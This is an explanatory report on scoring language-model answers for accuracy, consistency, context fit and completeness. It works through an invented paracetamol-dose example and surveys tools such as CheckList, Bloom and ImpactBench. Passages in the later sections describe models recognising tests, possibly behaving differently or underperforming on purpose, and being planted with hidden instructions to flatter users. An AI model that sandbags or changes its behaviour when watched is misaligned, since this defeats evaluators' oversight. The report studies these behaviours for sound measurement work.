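# Scoring the behaviour of large language models across prompts: factual accuracy, reasoning consistency, contextual alignment and completeness

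## What is measured when an answer is scored on four criteria

A large language model is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that produces text in reply to text. In a behaviour evaluation, evaluators give the model many prompts and score its answers against criteria they set in advance. Four criteria cover much of what a person wants from an informative answer. Its statements should be true (factual accuracy) and agree with one another (reasoning consistency). The answer should also suit the situation in which the person asked (contextual alignment) and contain what she needs to know (completeness).

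### From prompt to score

The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers. It may be a single question, or a question together with a long document, a set of instructions and ten earlier turns of conversation. Each prompt has a prompt scenario, the situation the test puts the model in, including the user's circumstances. A scorer grades the model's answer on one criterion at a time. The scorer may be a person, a simple rule that looks for a matching word, or a judge model, a second language model that often grades with a rubric (a written list of conditions a good answer meets). The evaluators then combine the scores from all prompts into an aggregate, such as the percentage of answers with no false statement.

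Terminology varies. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine governments and the European Union. It calls an individual question a "test item", a single attempt at it a "trial", and a set of tasks an "evaluation". It notes that many others call a set of tasks a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the testing activity as a whole.

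Testing of this kind treats the model as a black box, which is software engineers' long-standing term for checking whether a system gives the right output for an input without knowing its internal structure. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought the practice to language software. One advantage it gives is that an outsider can compare models from different companies without access to their training data or structure. The alternative is to look inside, at the numbers that make up the model and how they change as it processes a sentence. This can suggest why a model makes a mistake, whereas a black-box test shows only that the mistake occurred, on the prompts that somebody thought to try. Another weakness of black-box testing, which the Network's guide also raises, is that a model may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test.

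A program can score well overall and still fail almost completely on one kind of input. Ribeiro and colleagues tested programs that sort sentences into positive, negative and neutral. A version of the model BERT classified 92.7% of the sentences in a standard test set correctly, but it failed on 74% of sentences with a delayed negation, along the lines of "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great". Three commercial products failed on 98% or more. Those programs are obsolete and did a much simpler job than today's models, but averaging the scores of today's models can hide failures in the same way.

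### Why free-form answers are harder to score

A scorer can mark a multiple-choice answer by comparing its letter with the answer key, but a correct free-text answer can be worded in many ways. If tablets contain 500 mg each, then "at most six tablets a day", "three doses of two tablets" and "3,000 mg in 24 hours" all express the same limit, and a rule that searches for one of these phrases will reject the other two. A person or program therefore has to recognise that the answers mean the same thing. The best automatic tools for this are language models, which is a problem when the evaluators are testing language models.

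Answers can also be partly right. A model may give the correct dose but a wrong reason for it, and a single mark of right or wrong can't record both. The same model may also answer the same prompt differently on another occasion, because it draws each piece of text at random from a weighted list of candidates. Evaluators can reduce this randomness, but not all do. Every model in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) ran at a "temperature" of 1.0, a setting that leaves most of the randomness in place. One trial per prompt therefore gives a sample of the model's behaviour.

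The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns against scoring only what a machine can score easily, because a convenient stand-in can replace the quality the evaluators cared about. It advises them to justify any decision to automate and to check automatic scores against human judgments on a representative sample.

### Four criteria, none of them official

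Factual accuracy measures whether an answer's claims are true, judged against evidence about the world. Reasoning consistency measures whether each step follows from the one before, whether the conclusion follows from the steps, and whether the model avoids contradicting itself when the same question is reworded. Contextual alignment measures whether the answer fits the supplied documents, the instructions, the earlier conversation and what the user has disclosed about herself. Completeness measures whether the answer includes the information the user needs.

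No standards body has set these four criteria. The international standards organisation ISO is preparing a specification on the quality of prompt-based text systems, but in June 2026 it was still a working group's draft. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in its call for comments, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". A later NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), offers a four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessments, because NIST considers that requirements differ too much between applications. Other evaluators divide the field differently. The fact-checking charity Full Fact, for example, has five criteria. The choice of four is a working decision, and evaluators who adopt it still have to define each criterion for their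 own prompts.

"Contextual alignment" is the least precise of the four labels. In AI research, "alignment" most often means agreement between a system's behaviour and human values. *ContextAdapt* (2026) follows that sense and tests whether models apply honesty, autonomy and confidentiality differently where professional norms differ. *CUPID* (2025) uses "contextualized alignment" to mean agreement with a preference that the user has already shown in a similar situation. The judge's instruction in *Drift No More?* (2025) is closer to the meaning adopted here. It asks for a score from 1 to 5 for how faithful an answer is to the user's goal and profile, given the conversation so far. *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) calls a similar idea "goal alignment" and illustrates why it should be scored separately. An essay on molecular genetics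 may meet every general standard of quality and still be useless to a user who wanted the ideas applied to IT systems.

An answer's fit with a supplied document is called grounding. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) classes grounding as one form of factuality, alongside accuracy about the world. This report places it under contextual alignment because documents can be wrong, and a model that repeats an error from a supplied leaflet gives an answer that is grounded but false.

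### One answer with four faults

Suppose a user writes that her doctor allows "no more than 3 g of paracetamol a day". She has 500 mg tablets and asks how to take them. The model's answer contains four statements:

1. Adults can take up to 4 g in 24 hours.
2. This is 10 tablets.
3. Paracetamol is in the same drug class as ibuprofen.
4. Doses should be at least four hours apart.

The exchange is invented, but a scorer can check it against real guidance. According to *Paracetamol for adults*, a page from Britain's National Health Service last reviewed in March 2026, one dose is one or two 500 mg tablets, with at least four hours between doses and a maximum of eight tablets in 24 hours. Eight tablets contain 4 g of paracetamol, so the first and last statements are true.

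The claim about drug class is false. The NHS's *Ibuprofen for adults (Nurofen)* describes ibuprofen as a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID) that people can take with paracetamol but should not combine with other NSAIDs. A medical review, *Cancer Pain Is Not One-Size-Fits-All*, puts paracetamol in a separate class, the aniline derivatives. A lenient scorer might object that both drugs are painkillers, as the NHS commonly calls them. Evaluators need to settle how to read such a claim before scoring starts, or two careful scorers will disagree about whether it is true.

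The 10 tablets are a different sort of mistake, because a reader can catch it without a medical source. Dividing 4 g by 500 mg gives 8, so the daily limit, the tablet size and the tablet count cannot all be right. The tablet count is also the most dangerous part of the answer, because ten tablets contain 5 g, which is 2 g over the doctor's limit and more than the packet allows anyone. The NHS advises people who have exceeded the packet dose to contact its 111 helpline.

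The answer also does not account for the doctor's limit of 3 g a day, which allows this user six tablets. Her doctor may have good reasons for it, since the NHS notes that adults under 50 kg may need a lower dose and that paracetamol may not suit people with liver or kidney conditions. A fact-checker using the NHS page would still approve the first statement, because 4 g is the correct limit for adults in general, even though it is the wrong limit for her.

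The answer also omits the warning in the NHS's *Cautions with other medicines* that taking two medicines that both contain paracetamol risks an overdose. People may not know which medicines contain it. The NHS's *Taking co-codamol with other medicines and herbal supplements* lists co-codamol itself, co-dydramol, Tramacet, migraine remedies and some cough and cold remedies as medicines that contain paracetamol. The answer also leaves out the number of tablets in a single dose, which is close to the literal question.

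| Criterion | What the scorer asks | Fault in the answer | Other criterion it touches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Are the statements true? | Paracetamol in ibuprofen's drug class | None |
| Reasoning consistency | Do the statements agree and follow? | 4 g converted into 10 tablets | Factual accuracy: the count is false |
| Contextual alignment | Does the answer fit its context? | General 4 g limit in place of her 3 g | Completeness: her own limit is missing |
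| Completeness | Is the needed information there? | No warning about other medicines with paracetamol | None |

Two of the four faults count under two criteria each. An evaluator who averages the four scores without noticing this will penalise the tablet error twice and the drug-class error once. The extra weight may be defensible here, since the tablet error is the worse of the two, but it would be accidental.

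Giving each answer a single verdict avoids the double counting but hides what is wrong with the answer. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), a response is "incorrect" if it contains a factual inaccuracy, an omission, a contradiction or any of several other defects. Such a verdict may be enough for a study of whether models get a fact right. But a developer who wants to fix the paracetamol answer needs to know which faults it has, because poor arithmetic and disregard for the user's circumstances need different fixes. The Network's guide advises evaluators to identify the components of what they measure and score them separately where they can.

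The separation shows up in real answers as well. Cheng and colleagues report that one model's description of a photograph of a mural mentioned all four facts that human annotators had marked as essential, and so scored 100% for coverage. But it described the artist's signature as white, where the annotators had recorded black. The description failed because the benchmark counts an answer as accurate only if it covers most of the essential facts and contains no contradiction.

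### Precision, recall and abstention

Two fractions turn the example into numbers. Precision is the share of the claims in an answer that are supported:

precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer

To compute it, the scorer first splits the answer into atomic claims, short statements that can each be checked separately. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) uses a judge model to list the claims, mark each one "Yes" or "No" and copy out the source sentence that supports each "Yes". The paper calls the share of claims marked "Yes" faithfulness.

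The paracetamol answer makes four claims. Two are correct according to the NHS pages, so precision is 2/4, or 50%. If the scorer counts only the claims that are right for this particular user, the 4 g limit is excluded and precision falls to 1/4 for the same answer. A precision figure therefore means little unless the reader knows what the claims were checked against. Precision also gives every claim the same weight, so the error about drug class lowers the score as much as the advice that could lead to an overdose.

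Recall looks from the other side. It starts from reference facts, the single pieces of information that a good answer to the prompt should contain:

recall = reference facts in the answer ÷ all reference facts

A reasonable list for this prompt has four entries: one or two tablets per dose, at least four hours between doses, no more than six tablets in 24 hours, and no other medicine that contains paracetamol. The answer includes only the four-hour gap, so recall is 25%. Another person might add the NHS's advice not to take paracetamol for more than three days unless a doctor says so, and recall would drop to 20%. People could disagree about whether that advice belongs on the list, since a doctor is already involved.

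A model can improve either precision or recall while worsening the other. The sentence "Take no more than six tablets in 24 hours" has perfect precision and a recall of 25%. A page of loosely relevant advice may include every reference fact but also several falsehoods. Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern on questions about images, using yes-or-no versions of the two measures. Google's Gemini 3 Pro covered the essential facts in 68.4% of its answers and avoided contradictions in 57.3%, while the figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 were 59.9% and 64.7%. Gemini 3 Pro passed both tests in 46.1% of its answers and GPT-5 in 44.1%, a difference well within the margin of error. Both models date from 2025 and have successors, but anyone who saw only the combined figures would have thought that the two performed almost equally well and had the same strengths and weaknesses.

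Abstention, which means declining to answer (for example, by saying "I don't know"), is sometimes the right response. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* instructed models to answer only from the supplied text and to say when it was insufficient. A judge model then sorted the responses into "I don't know", correct and wrong. If the only categories had been correct and wrong, an honest refusal would have received the same label as a fabrication.

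How evaluators count abstentions can reverse a ranking. On the FACTS questions that models had to answer from memory, OpenAI's o3 was right on 57.0% of all questions and GPT-5 on 55.7%. But GPT-5 declined 13.3% of them and o3 only 1.9%, so GPT-5 led on the questions each model attempted, with 64.3% right compared with 58.2% for o3. A model can raise its score on the first measure by guessing instead of declining, since some guesses are right. Which measure to prefer depends on how much harm a wrong answer can do, which can be serious for questions about medicine doses.

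If the model had told the paracetamol user only to ask her pharmacist, the answer's recall would be zero. Its precision would be zero divided by zero because it makes no claims to check, so evaluators have to decide beforehand whether to count that as a perfect score, a failure or neither.

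## Building a set of prompts that covers the situations of interest

The paracetamol prompt tests how a model handles one user, one doctor's limit and one tablet size. A model that answers it well may still fail when a parent asks about a child, when the limit appears in a letter pasted ten messages earlier, or when the user forgets to mention the tablet size. Evaluators therefore need prompts for all the situations they care about. They list the behaviours and situations, arrange them in a grid, write or collect prompts for each cell, and create variations of those prompts. Then they discard the bad prompts, check that the rest test what they should, and keep some private.

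*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, reports widespread gaps in construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* that the makers of 21.7% of these benchmarks did not define the quality they were testing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, meaning that their makers used prompts that were easy to get. Such a benchmark can produce the same score every time even if its prompts leave out much of the subject.

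### The grid

CheckList, a testing method that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed in 2020, arranges tests in a grid. The rows are capabilities, such as understanding negation, following the order of events or handling typing errors, and the columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with known answers to check one behaviour. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the output. A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should shift the output in a known direction.

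Templates produce the test cases in bulk. The template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" yields "I didn't love the food", "I can't say I like the service" and every other combination of words from its three lists. Google's commercial sentiment classifier of the time failed 76.4% of these negation cases. In an invariance test, swapping one place name for another changed 20.8% of its predictions. In a directional test, adding an insult such as "You are lame" to tweets about airlines made the score noticeably more positive for 34.6% of them. A practical advantage of invariance and directional tests is that nobody needs to know the right label for the original tweet.

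The same three tests work on free-form answers. An example template is "My doctor allows no more than {limit} of paracetamol a day. I have {strength} tablets. How many can I take?" Filling it in with 3 g and 500 mg gives a base prompt, and each altered version of that prompt is a variant.

| Test type | Case | What the answer should say |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | 3 g limit, 500 mg tablets | No more than six tablets in 24 hours |
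| Invariance | The same, with "paracetamol" misspelt | Still six |
| Invariance | The same, with the tablet strength before the limit | Still six |
| Directional expectation | The limit falls from 3 g to 2 g | Fewer tablets than before |

The last column depends on the evaluators' judgment about which changes matter. Replacing "my doctor" with "my neighbour" is also a one-word change, but it should alter the answer. A change of country makes no difference to the mood of a tweet, while in a medical question it can change the name of the drug and the helpline number. If the evaluators get this wrong, they will mark a model down for noticing something they overlooked. (How stable answers should be across variants belongs with reasoning consistency.)

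A user study by Ribeiro and colleagues suggests that the list of capabilities is the most useful part of the method, because it leads people to test things they would otherwise miss. They gave 18 people two hours each to test a program that detects duplicate questions. The six who worked unaided covered 3.2 capabilities on average and found 2.2 bugs they considered worth fixing. Another six, who received a short list of capabilities, covered 7.5 and found 5.5 such bugs. The remaining six also had templates, which raised the number of cases per test from 5 to 198, but the number of bugs rose only to 6.2. These groups are small, and the gap between 5.5 and 6.2 could easily be chance.

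CheckList's rows are linguistic capabilities. For informative answers, it is more useful to make the rows situations, such as a user with a personal limit, an error in the supplied leaflet, a question that omits a necessary detail, or a user who corrects herself halfway through. The columns can be the four criteria. Gaps are easier to see in this grid than in a list of 500 prompts. The grid also grows quickly, so evaluators have to decide which cells to write prompts for. The number of prompts each cell needs depends on how precise a score they want.

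### Where the prompts come from

Experts know which mistakes matter, and they can write the reference facts along with the prompt. But their time is expensive, and they tend to write tidy questions. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) criticises test prompts for social bias as often short, static and artificial, which makes it unclear how the results carry over to real conversations. Templates are cheap and give exact control, but they produce many prompts that differ in only a word or two.

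Prompts taken from real conversations reflect what people ask and how they ask it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took recent ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. They then had an unreleased model write the next reply, to forecast how often it would misbehave once it was public. For comparison they used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that staff had selected because earlier models handled them badly. In 13 comparisons, a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release. The ordinary conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts in 7, which is about what chance would give. Thirteen comparisons are not many, and they concern misbehaviour rather than the four criteria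 here. Still, the result fits the expectation that hard prompts reveal how a model fails but poorly predict how often it fails in ordinary use.

Samples of real traffic also have gaps. The OpenAI sample excluded business customers, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file. An evaluator testing how well a model sticks to supplied documents would therefore miss many relevant cases. Dangerous but rare situations may not appear at all.

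Outsiders usually can't get recent traffic. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, instead used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in return for free access. The estimates from WildChat of how often OpenAI's models misbehave were wrong by a factor of about three on average, which is better than one might expect from data that old. They were far worse for misbehaviour involving long tasks and tool use. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello.

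Adversarial selection means keeping the prompts that some model gets wrong. Evaluators use it when a test has become too easy. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) examined one such method in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. The method trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representation of the questions, discards the questions that most of the classifiers answer correctly, and repeats the process. They used 18 models in turn as the filter. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest model, none exceeded 45%, where guessing gives about 33%.

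Filtering made the test harder but also less fair. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter, and models built on the same base as the filter lost more than the others. The filter also kept a disproportionate share of questions on which human annotators disagreed, so comparisons depended on the most disputed answers. Those 18 models are long obsolete, but the same can happen today when evaluators drop every prompt that a particular model answers well, because the score then depends partly on that model's weaknesses. Reporting the score on the unfiltered set as well reduces the problem, and using several models from different companies as filters should too.

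Having a language model write the prompts is now the cheapest way to fill a large grid, but the resulting tests tend to favour the model that wrote them. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write test questions with answers, then gave every model every test. They divided each model's accuracy by the average of all seven, so that 1 means average performance, and compared this ratio with the one from tests written by people. On a model's own test, the ratio was higher by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. A model of average mathematical ability would therefore appear about 10% better than average on its own test.

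Yuan and colleagues traced most of this advantage (67% in mathematics and 80% in language understanding) to wrong answers in the answer key. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to repeat it when taking the test, so it gets credit for the wrong answer. The rest came from choosing topics the model is good at and phrasing questions in a familiar style. They address this by using several writers, which pool their topics, paraphrase one another's questions and check one another's answers. Tests built this way correlated at 0.833 with human-written ones, up from 0.655.

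The advantage does not always appear. *RoleConflictBench* (2025), which tests how models weigh conflicting social roles, compared scenarios from several writers and found no benefit for GPT-4.1 on those it had written. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) did find a bias in translation, partly because a model that wrote both the text and its reference translation avoided texts it could not translate well. Evaluators can therefore remove much of the risk by letting a model write only the situation and taking the reference facts from elsewhere. For the paracetamol prompts, these would come from the NHS pages.

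### Bloom, from description to scenarios

Bloom, an open-source tool from Anthropic, automates the whole process. An evaluator describes a behaviour, and language models write the scenarios, hold the conversations and score them. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, built it for traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The evaluator puts the description into a configuration file called the seed, together with any example conversations, the choice of model for each stage, the maximum length of a conversation and other settings. Four stages follow:

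1. **Understanding.** A model reads the description and examples and writes a fuller account of what to measure and why.
2. **Ideation.** A model writes the scenarios. Each one specifies the situation, the user, the standing instructions for the model under test and the ways in which the behaviour might appear.
3. **Rollout.** A model plays the user, and any software tools the scenario calls for, in a conversation with the model under test. It stops when the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
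4. **Judgment.** A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and also for qualities such as realism. Another model then writes a report on the whole suite.

The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. The models write new text on every run, so the same seed gives different prompts each time, and Anthropic asks users to cite the seed with any result. Evaluators who need identical prompts for every model can keep the prompts fixed, but only for single questions.

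Bloom's diversity setting controls how varied the scenarios are. At 0.2, in a suite of 50 conversations, the model writes ten distinct scenarios and then four altered versions of each. Anyone who reads a Bloom result therefore needs to know this setting as well as the size of the suite.

Gupta and colleagues could not check Bloom's rates against the truth, because nobody knows how often a given model really shows a trait. They tested instead whether Bloom could tell ordinary Claude models from ones given hidden instructions to behave oddly, for example to flatter users, defend the moral worth of objects or grow more cheerful as a conversation went on. They ran 50 conversations with each altered model and 50 with its unaltered counterpart, and kept the instructions from the judge. Bloom separated the two on nine of ten traits. The exception was self-promotion, and when the team read those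 transcripts, they found the unaltered model promoted itself about as often.

This is good evidence that Bloom detects large differences, but weaker evidence that it detects small ones, because the hidden instructions used the same description of the trait that the team had put in the seed. Two ordinary models will rarely differ in a way that matches the seed so closely. The test also depends on the judge, and a later section covers how well the judge agrees with people.

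The scenarios depend heavily on the model that writes them. In a further experiment, four models each wrote 100 political questions from the same description. GPT-5 wrote almost only neutral ones. Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any of the others, and Kimi K2 leaned conservative more often. Two evaluators using the same definition of political bias could therefore give a model quite different tests. The model that plays the user also affects the scores. With GPT-5 in that role, the model altered to show growing cheerfulness scored only about one point above the unaltered one, compared with about six points with other models.

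Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom when the judge has to check objective correctness, such as the solution to a hard mathematical problem, or when two prompts must differ by exactly one word. That rules it out for many tests of factual accuracy and most invariance tests. It is better suited to contextual alignment, where the evaluator wants to see whether a model remembers the doctor's limit after several turns of conversation.

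### Screening what a model has written

Evaluators have to remove generated scenarios that are confused, implausible or irrelevant. *PropensityBench* (2025) checks scenarios after every stage of generation, using fixed rules and a judge model. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had two models write 30 scenarios for each of seven areas of emotional support. They kept a scenario only if it reached the minimum score on every quality criterion. With a threshold on the average score instead, a vivid scenario could have passed even if it tested the wrong thing.

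ImpactBench, published in October 2026, uses a model to generate scenarios on a large scale and adds human checks. It measures how models affect their users' wellbeing, with 809 metrics that each describe one behaviour. Each metric has three base scenarios, and each base scenario has a teenage and an adult version. This gives 4,854 scenarios, or 48,540 conversations across the ten models tested. In one example, a student has to choose between a design course and a programming course and presses the model to decide for her. The metric is whether the model still invites her to weigh her own interests. She is at secondary school in the teenage version and in continuing education in the adult version, but the choice and the pressure are the same.

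Another model plays the user, so repeated conversations could diverge. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues limit this with "anchors", which are moves the simulated user must make at set points, such as mentioning an enrolment deadline in the third turn. When they repeated conversations, the rate at which two runs differed in which of the scenario's objectives they covered was 6.1% with anchors and 18.9% without.

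Ten of ImpactBench's own experts reviewed scenarios for about a tenth of its metrics. They gave 76% of these scenarios one of the top two marks, out of four, for being a realistic and useful test. In 71% of the conversations they sampled, they judged that the simulated user put significant or extreme pressure on the model. The pass rates therefore describe models under pressure, and the same models may well do better with an ordinary user.

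Evaluators can also audit a finished set. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) examines tests for customer-service agents, in which each task pairs a customer's request with the behaviour that the company's written policy calls for. Judge models score from 1 to 10 how well the expected behaviour fits the request and the policy. They also, in effect, count the filled cells in the grid by calculating coverage, which is the share of the policy's rules that at least three tasks test. A task tests a rule by having the customer ask for something the rule forbids.

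The team tested the audit by deliberately damaging some benchmarks. They swapped the expected behaviours between tasks in 20% of the set, then in up to 80%, and the scores fell steadily. Scores also fell when they paired airline tasks with a shop's policy. Agreement with the only human annotator, who reviewed 50 tasks, was moderate to strong.

τ³-bench, a handmade benchmark, did poorly in the audit. On its 50 airline tasks, the fit between request and expected behaviour scored 3.5 with one judge and 4.5 with another, and coverage was 31% or 46%, depending on the judge. Some of this poor result is an artefact of the audit's method. τ³-bench often records only the final outcome, such as whether the agent should approve a cancellation, and a judge that looks for a full description will give that a lower score. It also has only half as many airline tasks as the generated sets, so it is harder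 to reach three tasks per rule. The difference between the two judges is another reason to treat such figures as a guide to where to look.

Checking scenarios one at a time will miss near-duplicates. If half the prompts come from one template, half the score depends on one situation. Comparing the wording will catch the obvious cases, but two prompts with few words in common may still test the same thing. Evaluators who want variants, perhaps to see whether rewording changes the answer, can average the results within each scenario before calculating the overall score, so that each situation counts once.

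Bloom can also filter conversations after they finish, dropping those that its judge rates as unrealistic or in which the model said it was being tested. In one trial, this slightly raised the measured rate of the behaviour. The filter is a drawback when comparing models, because different models may call out different scenarios as tests, and each model is then scored on a different set.

### Leaked prompts and models that recognise a test

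Developers train models on web text, which can include published test prompts and their answers. A model may then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. This is called contamination, and it distorts comparisons because it helps only the models trained on the test. Yuan and colleagues noticed that some of their seven models did relatively worse on nearly every newly generated test than on the public, human-written ones, and attributed the difference to contamination of the public tests.

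Evaluators usually guard against leaks by keeping some prompts private. They can divide the set at random, publish one part and hold back the other. A model that does much better on the published part has probably been trained on it. However, outsiders can't check private prompts for errors, and a company that runs its model on its own servers still receives every prompt the evaluators send. Anthropic offers Bloom partly as an alternative, because a seed can produce new scenarios when the old ones have leaked. Templates make leaked prompts even simpler to replace. For example, changing the doctor's limit from 3 g to 2.5 g changes the correct answer from six tablets to five.

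Models can often tell a test from real use, and fresh prompts do not solve this problem. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of test conversations and real ones and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors, and most of the benchmarks in the study were easy to recognise.

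These figures probably overstate what happens in an ordinary evaluation, because the researchers asked the models directly whether they were being tested. A model that can answer that question may never consider it unprompted. Recognising a test also doesn't always change a model's answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one finding that models which remark on being tested behave much as they otherwise would, and another that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. But it also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to judge whether a model was aligned with human values because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

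Suspecting a test probably affects a model's behaviour more on some criteria than on others. A model can do little to improve its recall of a date, though it could look up the answer if it has web access, or underperform on purpose. It can more easily become more cautious, thorough and attentive to the user. Prompts from real conversations help because, as Williams and colleagues found, models suspected a test about as rarely with them as in live use. When evaluators have to write their own prompts, Li and colleagues recommend measuring how recognisable they are as tests and publishing that figure next to the score.

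## Turning a free-form answer into a score

Evaluators need a rule that turns each of a model's answers into a number. Rules that account for more of an answer's meaning cost more to apply. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) collects rough prices from earlier studies. Scoring 1,000 answers costs about one cent with exact match, ten cents with BERTScore (a measure of similarity in meaning), $10 to $50 with a judge model and over $1,000 with human raters.

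### Comparing an answer with a reference answer

Exact match compares the answer with a reference answer. A program usually converts both to lowercase and removes punctuation, then gives 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are not. This works when the prompt restricts the answer to a number, a date or a letter. If the reference is "6", the answer "six" scores 0 unless somebody has listed it as an alternative. Searching the answer for the word "six" allows for different wording, but it also accepts wrong answers that contain the word, such as "take six at once".

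Fixed checks like these are still useful because evaluators can easily repeat them after every change. Commey used them on 30 prompts to see whether answers cited their sources and contained the required content. When he added general-purpose rules to the prompts, Qwen 2.5, a small open model, went from 26 passes to 9.

Word overlap gives partial credit. Token F1 splits both texts into words and counts the ones they share. Precision is then the shared words divided by the words in the answer, and recall is the shared words divided by the words in the reference. F1 combines the two:

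F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "do not take more than eight tablets" and the answer is "do take more than eight tablets". All six words of the answer are in the reference, so precision is 1. Only "not" is missing, so recall is 6/7 and F1 is 0.92. The answer means the opposite of the reference but gets a nearly perfect score. "Eight tablets is the daily maximum" is correct, but it shares only two words with the reference and scores 0.31.

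ROUGE, a family of measures developed for summaries, has the same weakness. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Both give the dangerous answer 0.92 when precision and recall are combined as above. ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, so it penalises the missing "not" a little more, but it still gives the dangerous answer 0.73 and the correct one 0.18.

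Embedding similarity can capture the closeness in meaning between "tablets" and "pills". An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The program computes one for the answer and one for the reference, then measures how similar they are, usually on a scale with a maximum of 1. BERTScore does this word by word, pairing each word with its closest counterpart in the other text. But two sentences on the same subject can have similar embeddings even if one contains a "not" or a different number. According to Commey, BERTScore typically has a correlation of 0.40 to 0.60 with human judgments, and judge models have a correlation of 0.70 to 0.85, though both vary a lot with the task.

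An entailment model estimates whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. It should therefore catch the missing "not", but the direction of the comparison matters. "Take no more than six tablets" implies "take no more than eight", so if the reference limit is eight, an answer that wrongly says six would pass a check of whether the answer implies the reference. Evaluators who want the two texts to mean the same have to run the check both ways. Developers mostly train these models on short texts, so evaluators usually split long answers into atomic claims first, as the section on long answers explains.

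A judge model can compare answers with fewer restrictions. It receives the prompt, the reference answer and the answer being scored, and decides whether the two answers agree. It can work out that "three doses of two tablets" means six tablets, which none of the simpler methods does reliably. It can also make mistakes, which are measured in a later section.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Assistant, Many Memories*, use a judge model to score an assistant that takes part in group chats. They divide each reference answer into facts, and the judge decides whether the reply contains each one, in any wording. Recall is the share of these reference facts that the reply contains. The judge also counts any other factual points, and precision is the share of all the factual points in the reply that are reference facts.

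This is a stricter kind of precision than the share of supported claims. It gives the paracetamol answer 25% instead of 50%, because the true statement about the 4 g limit is not among the reference facts. Penalising true extras makes sense when somebody asks what time the group is meeting, but less so for open-ended requests, where a good answer may contain useful information missing from the reference.

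Hu and colleagues therefore use reference facts to score only their 1,374 questions about what people said in the chat, and rubrics to score the other 1,021 prompts, which ask for things like a plan or a reminder. On the factual questions, the best system with an external memory scored 0.621, while the same underlying model scored 0.570 when it could read the full chat. On the open-ended requests, the memory system scored only 0.247 and the model with the full chat scored 0.431. Evaluators who had tested only the questions with reference facts would have picked the memory system, which was the worse assistant.

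### Ratings and comparisons

With direct rating, a person or judge model reads the prompt and the answer and picks a number on a scale. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) uses 5-point scales for medical interviews. On the scale for how well the clinician established the patient's medical history, 1 means "unsystematic, unpractised, and unprofessional" and 5 means thorough, systematic, fluent and professional. Scorers can also mark a case as one they cannot rate.

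Such a scale takes minutes to write and works for every prompt in the set. But these descriptions cover only the two ends, so scorers have to decide what separates a 3 from a 4 and how to score an interview that is thorough but not fluent. The score also doesn't show the reason for it, since a 3 may mean one serious fault or several small ones. A 10-point scale allows finer distinctions, provided that scorers can tell a 6 from a 7. Bloom's main result depends on that distinction because it uses a threshold of 7.

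In pairwise comparison, the scorer picks the better of two answers to the same prompt instead of rating each on a scale, and the evaluators turn many such choices into a win rate or a ranking. People often agree more on these choices than on ratings, which Commey attributes to the simpler task. However, comparing every pair of ten models takes 45 comparisons per prompt. The result also doesn't show whether the better answer is good enough. An answer that allows the paracetamol user ten tablets would beat one that allows twelve, even though both doses are too high.

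### HealthBench and its rubrics

A rubric replaces the overall impression with separate yes-or-no verdicts on specific conditions. The best-known example is HealthBench, a test of health advice that OpenAI published in May 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations, each ending with a user's message for the model to answer. According to HLTH (2025), a health-industry outlet, 262 physicians worked on the project, and its rubrics contain 48,562 conditions, or about ten per conversation.

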